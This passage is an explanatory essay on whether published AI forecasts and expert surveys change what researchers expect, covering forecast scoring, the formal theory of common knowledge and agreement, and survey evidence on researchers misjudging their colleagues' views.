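# Public prediction records and common knowledge: whether published forecasts change what AI researchers expect

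## What public prediction records are, and the argument for keeping them

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level. In conversation it usually shrinks to a single year, the one by which the person gives the event a 50% chance. The level varies from speaker to speaker. Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. Surveys of researchers often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided. Much depends on the choice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the median answers from one 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. (Their report, for the research organisation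 RAND, is a bit of a curiosity: language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

A public prediction record is a dated, published forecast, kept so that somebody can score it later. It includes resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding what happened. Some forecasters keep these records partly in the hope of giving a research community shared reference points for its arguments. It is hard to establish whether the records have changed what AI researchers expect, because researchers could also see AI systems improving over the same period.

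In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) argues for writing forecasts down and complains that people with confident opinions about AI keep them vague. He says they will claim that AIs can never reason, but avoid claims that events could refute, such as that an AI system will never beat a human at Go.

### The kinds of record

The simplest arrangement is a contest in which a sponsor writes the questions, pays forecasters for accuracy and publishes the results. The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt sponsored one in 2021 with questions about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems). Metaculus, a crowd platform, runs a permanent contest that anyone can enter. It combines the answers to each question into an aggregate forecast and scores thousands of forecasters. The site lists about 1.9 million predictions on 10,357 questions, of which 5,463 have resolved.

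Expert surveys recruit people for their knowledge of the field, whether or not they are good at forecasting. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the group wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues and got 2,778 replies, according to its *FAQ*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

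The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. Each month FRI surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

Other records are closer to stories. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the coming years in enough dated detail that its authors could later grade it against events. Some records are yearly lists. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has nine forecasts to be graded next year, including one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on liability for purchases that AI agents make.

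Progress trackers are regularly updated public measurements of what AI systems can do. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, keeps a dashboard of benchmark results, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, plots the length of task that these systems can complete. The trackers contain no forecasts, though readers can make their own by extending the trends.

### Writing, resolving and scoring a forecast

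Suppose there is a benchmark called CodeTrial with 400 programming problems, and today's best AI system solves 60% of them. Someone could ask forecasters whether any AI system will solve at least 90% by 31 December 2027. People could dispute the result, because this wording leaves open whether a system gets one attempt at each problem or fifty, and whether the developer or the benchmark's maintainers do the measuring. A careful question-writer would specify one attempt per problem, on the problem set as it stood when the question opened, with the maintainers' public leaderboard as the source. On the closing date, somebody reads the leaderboard and resolves the question yes or no.

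Forecasting questions can be hard to resolve when a result is measured differently from what the rules require, or when a definition changes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from November 2024 to January 2025, in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. On one programming benchmark, the organisers did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model before release, because it was a best-of-five result and their rules allowed one attempt. Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would rate its systems above certain levels on its own risk scorecard, which OpenAI then rewrote. Two had already resolved yes, but the two on weapons of mass destruction and persuasion were set to resolve as "ambiguous" because OpenAI had redefined the first category and dropped the second.

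Wording can also change what a number means. FRI gave its LEAP panel three scenarios for AI in 2030 and first reported a 23% chance of the "rapid" one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the framing. The discussion that followed also revealed that FRI had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the closest match, rather than how likely each scenario was. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid" may be nearly certain that it will not come true. FRI has since reworded the report.

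After resolution comes scoring. The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose Ana gives the CodeTrial question 70% and Ben, who has no idea, gives it 50%.

| Forecaster | Probability of yes | Score if yes | Score if no |
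|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Ben | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under this rule, Ana gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she reports 90% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.25, which is no better than Ben's score for saying 50%.

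It takes many questions to tell skill from luck, though. Suppose Ana is right that events like this happen 70% of the time, and Ben always forecasts 50%. He beats her on a single question 30% of the time. After ten independent questions, he is still ahead about 15% of the time and tied with her another 20%. Ana needs more than 80 questions before her average lead is two standard errors above zero. The survey on 2025 had eleven, according to a forecaster who reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence (she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on AI revenue). Those eleven were hardly independent, since one strong new model could change the outcomes of several at once.

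Timelines are even harder to score, because a forecast that gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 may not be scorable for two decades. The people who keep records therefore score forecasts about nearer events and hope that skill at those carries over to timelines.

### Who says that shared reference points are the aim

Epoch AI comes closest. Its *Making sense of AI* sets out the goal of "building a shared scientific foundation for thinking about AI", and its *Funders* page refers to "a better shared understanding of AI". In *What is Epoch?* (2025), the director, Jaime Sevilla, argues that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while everyone else, including researchers outside the AI companies, gets a limited and delayed view. He thinks decisions will be better on average if "we all collectively know more about AI". He does not promise agreement, and Epoch's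 own staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society. Some have left to found organisations based on very different beliefs about what to do.

Metaculus also has a collective aim, to "improve human reasoning and coordination". Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the platform's purpose in more everyday terms, as helping the public and policymakers anticipate the future, and gives its much-cited question on the arrival of AGI as an example.

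METR claims less in its official statements. Its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about capabilities, risks and mitigations, and its *Careers* page adds improving public understanding. Its staff went a little further in the interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. The founder, Beth Barnes, recalls that people could not agree on what current models could do, let alone extrapolate, and her colleague David Rein recalls wanting a "unified axis" for progress over a long period. Neither claims that such a common measure would bring researchers' timelines closer together. METR's *Why donate?* describes its research as "now central to forecasts" of AI's transformative impacts, but that page is an appeal for donations.

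FRI presents LEAP as a source of verifiable forecasts that help decision-makers plan. It also wants to map disagreement. METR (2025) describes a pilot in which METR and FRI questioned 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, partly to find out where experts disagree most.

The motto of AI Impacts (2024) is "Answering decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". Katja Grace, who leads its survey, thinks the results correct one false belief, that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. She is referring to the public's view of researchers, and the belief concerns risk rather than dates. She also warns that the forecasts are rough estimates. AI Digest, the explainer site that ran the survey on 2025, claims only to inform readers so that they can plan and draw their own conclusions.

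People who score forecasts tend to give another reason. In a post on the 2025 results, Epoch AI says that everyone calls AI progress fast, but few people say exactly how fast or whether anyone saw it coming.

### The argument in five premises

None of these statements is an argument that public records change researchers' expectations. A full argument needs five premises, each of which could be false.

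1. Publication makes a forecast, and later its score, common knowledge: everyone in the field knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is false if few researchers read the records, or if many do while supposing that their colleagues do not. Scoring alone will not do it. Carlini set up a questionnaire that emails people once a year to tell them how their predictions have held up, with names hidden by default. A participant may learn a great deal from that email while her colleagues learn nothing about her.

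2. Researchers misjudge what their colleagues expect, so there is something to correct. This is false if researchers, when asked to guess the typical timeline in their field, get it about right. Being wrong about AI is not enough here. They have to be wrong about each other.

3. Readers give published forecasts weight, and are right to. The first half fails if readers shrug the forecasts off. The second half fails if the forecasts carry no information that readers lack, or if the forecasters have mostly copied one another. Sarma and colleagues give some reason to doubt that shared evidence produces shared expectations: people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

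4. Scoring and tracking increase that weight. This is false if readers trust a forecaster with a good score no more than one with no score. It is also in trouble if the scores cannot separate the rival views. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives an awkward result from the survey on 2025: people whose median year for HLMI was 2030 or earlier did about as well as people who expected it later. A year of scoring gave readers little reason to prefer either camp. The problem is an old one, too. When researchers polled experts for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, the validation of partly unresolved forecasts came out among the top priorities, and in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still find that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

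5. Timelines have in fact moved because of the records. This is false if they would have moved just as far without them. The survey on 2025 shows how hard it is to tell. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and later respondents were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3's reported 24% had already passed the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. A new model looks like the obvious cause. But most respondents presumably met o3 as a score on a public benchmark, so the news about the AI system and the news from the yardstick arrived together.

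Some of these premises can be true while others are false. Researchers might find a forecast persuasive and revise their timelines without considering what their colleagues believe. The record would then have changed their minds as ordinary evidence, and the claims about common knowledge and misjudged colleagues would not help explain the change. The first four premises might also hold for a record that barely changed anyone's expectations, because everyone had already learned the same thing from using the models.

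### Whether timelines change any decision

Even if the whole argument is right, the effort might be wasted, because perhaps nothing that people do depends on a timeline. Elmore (2025) comes close to that view in *Enough about AI timelines*. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on the development of the most advanced models, and she thinks people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close. She argues that a good intervention should work across many timelines, and that a plan that changes with every update is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She also thinks the focus on timelines does harm, because people drop projects that would peak in 2029 and spend precious months looking for faster, worse ones, as if work finished after the median year of their forecast would be worthless. But she allows that a good estimate can inform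 a person's own work and help with outreach.

The most detailed reply in the thread, from a commenter called tlevin, grants that people plan too much around a median year. It then lists questions that affect people's decisions and do depend on timing: whether the current US administration will be in office when the biggest choices about AI come up, whether the people who make those choices will remember anything said in 2025, whether there is time for graduate school, whether philanthropists should spend now or later, and whether the most powerful systems will resemble today's closely enough for current safety research to apply to them. He also objects to the "we" in "what we need to know", because most of the people who may make the important decisions do not share the insiders' view, and he thinks empirically grounded forecasts have already won attention in governments. Elmore answers that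 timelines create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

Whether a revised forecast should change people's plans depends largely on the size of the revision. Another commenter, David Manheim, says the policies needed against mass unemployment or extinction are the same whether they are five years off or seven, which seems right. Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI and careers, rejects month-to-month changes of plan but thinks timelines shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider theirs. The disagreement between forecasting methods is at least that large. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, while the survey's estimate for HLMI is 2047. Some of that gap comes from different definitions, but it is long enough to cover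 a doctorate and several presidential terms. A record that helped close it could change what people do, but no one can claim the same for a record that shifts a median by four months.

Sarma and colleagues still partly agree with Elmore. They want governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive, and they think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show them what their own choices would change. They recommend contingency plans with observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own. Even if nobody published another date for AGI, planners would still need someone to measure such triggers in public.

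## Common knowledge, and what publication makes commonly known

The argument for public prediction records starts from the premise that publication makes a forecast common knowledge. In ordinary speech, "common knowledge" means little more than "widely known". Philosophers and economists use a much stricter definition, which few published forecasts come close to meeting.

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it. It is common knowledge when every member also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late and may suppose that nobody else has. When one student mentions it aloud to the class, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the lateness becomes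 common knowledge.

### Lewis's definition and Aumann's

The "and so on" is awkward, because nobody can think an infinite series of thoughts. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), got round this by describing the kind of event that makes the whole series available. Suppose the organisers of a survey project its median answer onto a screen in front of an entire research group. On Lewis's account, the median is common knowledge in the group if:

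- everyone there knows that the slide went up;
- anyone who knows that the slide went up can infer that everyone else knows it as well;
- anyone who knows that the slide went up can infer what the median is.

He also requires people to know that their colleagues draw the same conclusions from the slide as they do. Every further level then follows, even if nobody thinks it through. Readers of a web page can easily infer the median, but many people never see the page, and those who do can't infer from it that anyone else has.

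*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. It sorts the possible states of the world into cells for each person, so that two states share a cell if that person can't tell them apart. A state is reachable if a series of steps leads to it from the true state, where each step is between two states that somebody in the group can't tell apart. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every reachable state.

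### The muddy-children puzzle with three people

The usual illustration of common knowledge is a puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads. In the encyclopedia's version, three diners named Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other two faces but not their own.

Each of the three diners sees two messy faces, so each knows that at least one diner is messy. Each also knows that the others know it. Cathy can see the sauce on Mark, and she knows that Jennifer can see it too. But Cathy can't be sure that Jennifer knows that Mark knows, because Cathy's own face may be clean. If it were, Jennifer would see only one messy face, Mark's, and would have to allow that her own was clean too. If both their faces were clean, Mark would see no messy faces and wouldn't know that anyone was messy.

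Now the cook comes in and announces that at least one of them has a messy face. He will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. There are eight possible combinations of clean and messy faces, and the diners can rule them out as they go.

| Moment | Combinations that everyone can now strike off | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | None | 8 |
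| The announcement | All three clean | 7 |
| First bell, nobody moves | Exactly one messy | 4 |
| Second bell, nobody moves | Exactly two messy | 1 |
| Third bell | All three reach for a napkin | |

If only one diner were messy, that diner would see two clean faces and wipe their own at the first bell. Nobody does, so everyone can conclude that at least two are messy. If exactly two were messy, each of them would see only one messy face and wipe their own at the second bell. Nobody does, so at the third bell all three know that their own faces are messy.

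Every diner already knew what the cook announced, but without the announcement, no number of bells would have let them work out whether their own faces were dirty. Before it, any combination of clean and dirty faces is linked to any other by a chain in which some diner cannot tell each combination from the next. In Aumann's terms, this means that nothing about the faces is common knowledge. The announcement publicly rules out the "all clean" combination, and each time the bell rings and nobody responds, the diners can rule out more.

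### One email each, or one announcement

Geurts (2024) draws the same contrast with email. Betty can email Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow, or she can send one message to both. Either way, both men learn that she is coming, but after the separate emails neither knows that the other has heard.

Suppose the organisers of a timelines survey email the median, 2047, to each of ten researchers separately. One of them, Wanda, thinks her group's plans assume a much later date. At the next meeting, a colleague presents a plan that makes sense only if little happens before 2080. Wanda can't tell whether he has rejected the survey or never seen it, so she has to start by explaining it. She could skip that if the organisers had announced the result to all ten in one room. If her colleague then didn't mention 2047, everyone could conclude that he had heard the figure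 and discounted it, and he would know that they could. The announcement might not change anyone's timeline, but it would change what people had to explain to each other.

Most published forecasts fall between these cases. *Common Knowledge*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls such information "merely publicly known," meaning that anyone may have it, but no one can be sure that a given person does.

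### The forecast, the score and the truth

Publication might make three things commonly known: that the forecaster made the forecast, that it later scored well or badly, and that the predicted event will happen.

A dated page is good evidence that somebody made a forecast, provided the page describes the forecast correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report of its 23% figure for rapid progress misdescribed the forecast, and readers who took the figure for a plain probability shared a false belief about it. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what a group believes in this way may not be knowledge and may even be false.

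A score can become common knowledge in much the same way as a forecast, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. But people have to accept the resolution first. A reader who thinks the survey on 2025 should have counted o3's best-of-five result will calculate different scores from the same forecasts. Even when everyone accepts a score, they may disagree about what it shows. A whole field can know that a forecaster did well on eleven questions without knowing whether she was skilled or lucky.

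Publication can't make the truth of a forecast common knowledge before the event, because people can only know what is true, and nobody yet knows whether HLMI will arrive by 2047. The cook's announcement works because he has looked at the faces, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* add that it produces common knowledge only if he is telling the truth. A forecaster can't observe 2047 in advance, so she can at most produce a common belief that she is right, and readers will hold that belief only if they trust her.

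After the closing date, everyone may come to know what happened. If an AI system solves 90% of a benchmark's problems, the maintainers' leaderboard can make that common knowledge. But people would have learned it from the leaderboard even if nobody had made a forecast, so researchers who change their minds at that point may be responding to the result rather than the forecast.

### How far real publication falls short

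Suppose each of ten colleagues has a 60% chance of having read a forecast, independently of the others. The chance that all ten have read it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For that chance to reach 50%, each colleague's chance would have to be about 93%. Even if all ten have read it, the forecast may be only mutual knowledge, the lowest level of the hierarchy.

The odds look slightly better to a colleague who has read the forecast, who gives a 1% chance that all nine of the others have read it and a 73% chance that at least five have. That would be enough for many purposes. For example, someone who wants to use a forecast as a reference point in a discussion needs most of the people there to recognise it, and can explain it to the rest.

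Colleagues' reading isn't fully independent, either. If all ten follow the same chat channel and someone posts the forecast there, nearly all of them will have seen it, and they will know that about each other. So the way a group communicates can matter as much as the number of readers. The economist Michael Chwe built a model of this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with people deciding whether to join a revolt. The model applies equally to four researchers who are each willing to sign an open letter if at least three of the four will sign. Each knows how willing she and the people she talks to are.

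Four researchers are each willing to sign only if at least three sign in total. If they sit in a square and each talks only to her two neighbours, each knows of three willing signatories, counting herself, but nobody signs. The first researcher knows that the second is willing, but she also knows that the second doesn't know what the fourth thinks. The first doesn't know whether the third, who sits opposite her, is willing. If the third is not, the second knows of only two willing signatories, counting herself, and won't sign, so the first can't count on her. If instead three of the researchers all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them, those three have common knowledge that they are willing, and they sign. They don't need a public announcement because they all know who is talking to whom.

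In Chwe's model, news spreads faster through links between acquaintances than through links between close friends, but links between close friends build common knowledge faster because a person's close friends tend to know each other. A forecast that spreads quickly through a large field may therefore reach thousands of readers but become common knowledge only within particular laboratories and small groups of colleagues.

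### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that several rounds of acknowledgement might not fix this. In the encyclopedia's version of his example, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat dinner where their favourite chef is working, which is branch A of a restaurant with probability 0.51 and branch B otherwise. If they meet where the chef is, each gains 2. If they meet at the wrong branch, or if one of them goes to A alone, the payoff is 0. Anyone who goes to B alone pays for parking and loses 4.

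Only Lizzi knows where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer emails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of not arriving, so eventually one is lost and the exchange stops.

When the chef is at A, Lizzi has nothing to gain from going to B, so she goes to A. Joanna, with an empty inbox, thinks the chef is probably at A and goes there too. If the chef is at B and Lizzi has sent her message but received no confirmation, either her message or Joanna's reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely, because Joanna's reply could go missing only if Lizzi's message had arrived. So there is a better than even chance that Joanna has an empty inbox and is on her way to A. Lizzi would lose more than 1 on average by going to B and nothing by going to A, so she goes to A.

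Joanna faces the same problem one step later. She has received the message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing since. It is more likely than not that Lizzi never got the confirmation, and Joanna has worked out that Lizzi would then go to A, so Joanna goes to A too. The same reasoning applies to every later confirmation, so both of them go to A however many messages get through, as they would if they had no email.

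Rubinstein found this counterintuitive, since anyone would expect two people with seventeen confirmations to go to B. The philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes the result to the assumption that both players are perfectly rational and that this is common knowledge. A few messages are enough if each player thinks it likely enough that the other would simply go to B. That seems to describe real people better, though it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the rest of the theory. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variants of the game, extends the result to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all at once. AI researchers are such a group, because they gather at many conferences and never all in one place.

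### Common p-belief

If strict common knowledge is so fragile, a weaker condition may be more useful. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed one, common p-belief, in 1989. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines it by replacing knowledge with a minimum level of confidence, p. If p is 0.9, everyone must be at least 90% sure of the event, at least 90% sure that all the others are that sure, and so on.

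An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. Monderer and Samet showed that a claim is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe the claim with probability at least p.

They applied this to the email game and found that switching off the confirmations helps. Suppose Lizzi sends a single message, which arrives 95% of the time, and Joanna's computer never replies. Whenever the message arrives, Joanna knows it and Lizzi believes it with probability 0.95. Its arrival is therefore 0.95-evident, and it becomes common 0.95-belief that the chef is at B. If Joanna goes to B whenever she gets a message, Lizzi can expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7 from going there, so they can have their dinner. With confirmations off, Lizzi doesn't expect a reply, so the lack of one no longer gives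 her a reason to think that her message failed.

A forecast on a website resembles the single message, because readers don't confirm to the author that they have read it. Its effect depends on how likely each person thinks it is that the others have read it. If messages arrived only 60% of the time, Lizzi's expected payoff from going to B would be −0.4, and she would go to A. If ten colleagues each read a forecast with probability 0.6, the event that all ten have read it is only about 0.01-evident.

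Even common p-belief can break down when people see slightly different things. Kajii and Morris describe two people who each observe a point on something like a dial. If they always see the same point, whatever is true of it is common p-belief. If their readings can differ by any small amount, then for p above one half they can't reach common p-belief even in a claim as weak as "the pointer is outside this narrow sector". Someone who sees the pointer near the edge of the sector doubts the claim, someone who sees it a little further round doubts that the other person believes it, and the same reasoning extends around the whole dial. Lederman makes a similar argument about two people looking at the mast of a toy boat, and concludes that people never have common knowledge of anything. Daniel Immerman replies that the argument fails when people can rule out some of the intermediate heights in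 advance.

This worry seems minor for published forecasts. Two people who look at the same page will both read 2047, although they may remember different years a month later. The doubt also needs many steps to spread. On a dial where readings can differ by up to 1% of the way round, with p at 0.9, it could take about sixty levels of belief about belief to get all the way round, and nobody reasons that deeply. A more likely problem is that a colleague hasn't read the forecast.

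### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors (the probabilities they would assign before getting any private information), and their posteriors for an event (the probabilities they assign afterwards) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, however different their private information is. So if publication made everyone's forecasts common knowledge, forecasters with the same priors would have to make the same forecasts. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

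The proof uses the set of all states that Aumann's chains connect to the true one. This set consists of whole cells of Ana's information. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in every one of those cells, and the probability of the event given the whole set must also be q₁. The set also consists of whole cells of Ben's information, so by the same reasoning this same probability must be q₂. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

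Knowing each other's forecasts isn't enough. Aumann's example has four equally likely worlds, and the event happens in worlds 1 and 4. Ana can tell only whether the true world is among the first two or the last two, and Ben can tell only whether it is world 4.

| World | Event happens? | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true world) | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
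| 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

In world 1, Ana and Ben disagree. Her probability is 1/2, his is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Ben can't rule out world 3, where Ana would think world 4 was possible and wouldn't know whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or he was certain.

Ana and Ben now say their numbers aloud. Ben says 1/3. Ana already knew this, but hearing it said rules out world 4 for both of them. Ana then says 1/2. In world 3 she would have worked out by now that the event wasn't going to happen, and would have said 0, so Ben can rule out world 3 and moves to 1/2. Much like the diners after the cook's announcement, Ben has changed his forecast even though he and Ana only told each other numbers they both already knew.

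Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who share a prior and have finitely many possible pieces of information will reach a common posterior if they state their forecasts back and forth, revising each time. They also showed that agreement can take any number of steps, with both people repeating the same conflicting forecasts until the last step.

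People can also agree on a forecast that differs from the one they would make if they pooled their information. Suppose Ana has seen one toss of a coin, Ben has seen another, and they are asked whether the two tosses match. Each says 50%, and they will go on agreeing, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, and that exchanging forecasts nearly always leads directly to the forecast people would make with pooled information. But their result assumes that Ana and Ben each know what the other could have seen, and how it would have affected the other's forecast.

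Aumann has another coin example that is closer to real forecasting. Two people start out thinking every bias of the coin equally likely. One privately sees a head and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other privately sees a tail and puts it at 1/3. If both know that each has seen one toss, they exchange forecasts and settle on 1/2. But someone who had seen three heads and a tail would also say 2/3. If the forecast of 2/3 rests on one toss and the forecast of 1/3 rests on four, the pooled answer is 3/7, which nobody can work out from the forecasts alone. Published timelines have the same problem, because a median year may rest on an afternoon's thought or on months of modelling. Readers have less to guess when forecasters publish their evidence along with the number.

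### A published crowd median

Most public records contain a summary of many people's forecasts, and few readers study the individual answers. *Common Knowledge, Consensus, and Aggregate Information* (McKelvey and Page, 1986) has the most relevant result. It shows that, under certain conditions, people will agree if a single summary statistic of their posteriors is common knowledge. If the organisers repeatedly announce the statistic and everyone revises in light of each new value, the group will reach agreement after finitely many rounds. McKelvey and Page had in mind market prices and the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts repeatedly sees a summary of its own answers.

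However, the statistic must be "stochastically monotone", according to *Common Knowledge of a Multivariate Aggregate Statistic* (1995), which extends the theorem. Roughly, this means it must respond to every individual forecast, which a median may not do. Suppose three people forecast whether a new AI system will pass some test. Two have no idea and say 50%. The third has seen the unreleased system and knows the answer, so she says either 0% or 100%. The median is 50% in both cases, so nobody would learn anything from it, however often the organisers announced it. The mean would be either 33% or 67%, and the other two could immediately work out what she knew. Reports on AI timelines usually lead with the median, for the good reason that a few extreme answers can't move it much, but a single well-informed answer can't either. Publishing the full spread of answers would avoid the problem.

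The theorem also concerns people who answer the same question repeatedly, with nothing new happening between rounds. AI Impacts ran its first two surveys six years apart, and AI systems changed enormously in between, so no one could read the 2022 answers as a considered reply to the 2016 median. Metaculus comes closer to the theorem's conditions, since its forecasters can see the aggregate and revise their forecasts at any time.

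Aumann's theorem also has a version for imperfect publicity. In *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, Neeman (1993) reports that Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman reduced this limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. Two forecasts can therefore differ by at most five percentage points when p is 0.95, but by as much as forty when p is 0.6, which is enough to cover most disagreements people have about AI.

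### Why informed people still disagree

Aumann knew that people who respect each other's opinions "disagree heartily". Researchers who have read the same forecasts often disagree too, and in forecasting tournaments their disagreement can persist even after long, careful discussion.

Some researchers who seem to disagree are forecasting different events. The 2023 survey's medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the full automation of labour are nearly seventy years apart, so two people who each quote a different median could seem to disagree when they don't. Good resolution criteria help because they require both people to forecast the same event.

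Some readers don't take a published forecast at face value. In Aumann's account, people's posteriors become common knowledge when they tell each other their posteriors "and trust each other". A reader may suspect that a company's employee is talking up its product, or that a campaigner is choosing the most alarming figure she can defend. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whose paper on the theorem is called *Are Disagreements Honest?*, are quoted by Econlib as saying that someone's opinion can stand in for everything that person knows. This works only if the opinion is honest. Doubts about competence have a similar effect. Aumann suggests that people may respect a colleague's judgement and still suspect him of systematic biases, such as ignoring evidence that he finds unpleasant.

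The remaining possibility is that people have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that there is no rational basis for this, and that two people who had always received exactly the same information would assign the same probabilities to everything. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, though not conclusive evidence, since real people do disagree. According to the encyclopedia, the main argument for common priors comes close to restating Harsanyi's view.

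Priors about AI include assumptions about what the evidence means. Suppose Ana and Ben both give HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and then a new system doubles the best score on a well-known benchmark. Ana thinks such a jump is four times as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. Ben thinks the developers trained the system on problems like those in the test and would have got the jump either way. By Bayes' rule, Ana moves to 63% and Ben stays at 30%, even though both have seen the score and each knows the other has seen it. If a similar jump follows next year and neither has changed their mind about what benchmarks measure, Ana will be at 87% and Ben will still be at 30%.

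## Whether researchers know what their colleagues believe

The second premise in the argument for public prediction records is that researchers misjudge what their colleagues expect. Beliefs about what other people believe are called second-order beliefs. For example, a researcher's belief that most colleagues think HLMI is fifty years away can be false even if HLMI really is fifty years away. Pluralistic ignorance is a pattern of such errors in which most people in a group privately hold a view they think is rare.

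Suppose all ten members of a laboratory privately expect HLMI within fifteen years, but each thinks that only two of the others do. Nobody wants to look gullible, so each will mention her view only if she thinks at least half the laboratory shares it. They all stay silent, and each takes the silence as further evidence that she is in a minority. One person speaking up might not help much, because the others already assumed that a couple of their colleagues held this view. An anonymous vote with a published result would help a great deal, because it would show them that they all agree.

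A field's public position can also come to differ from its members' views without anyone keeping quiet out of embarrassment. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, describe several ways this can happen. A young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. An author may spend pages defending a claim that nearly all her readers accept, or base an argument on a consensus that doesn't exist. The paper takes the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession and suspected that its received wisdom reflected "what most people think most people think".

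### The 2022 survey of language researchers

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language. From May to June 2022, Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers about a series of contested statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each one on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then predicted what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%.

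In all, 480 people completed the survey. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. The survey closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the opinions it recorded are dated. It is still unusually direct evidence of how well AI researchers knew what their colleagues believed.

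| Statement | Share who agreed | What respondents predicted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | A similar split |
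| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | A similar split |

The largest error in the survey was about scaling, where respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in it. They underestimated support for linguistic structure and for work with other sciences. Only 11% chose the correct band for support for work with other sciences.

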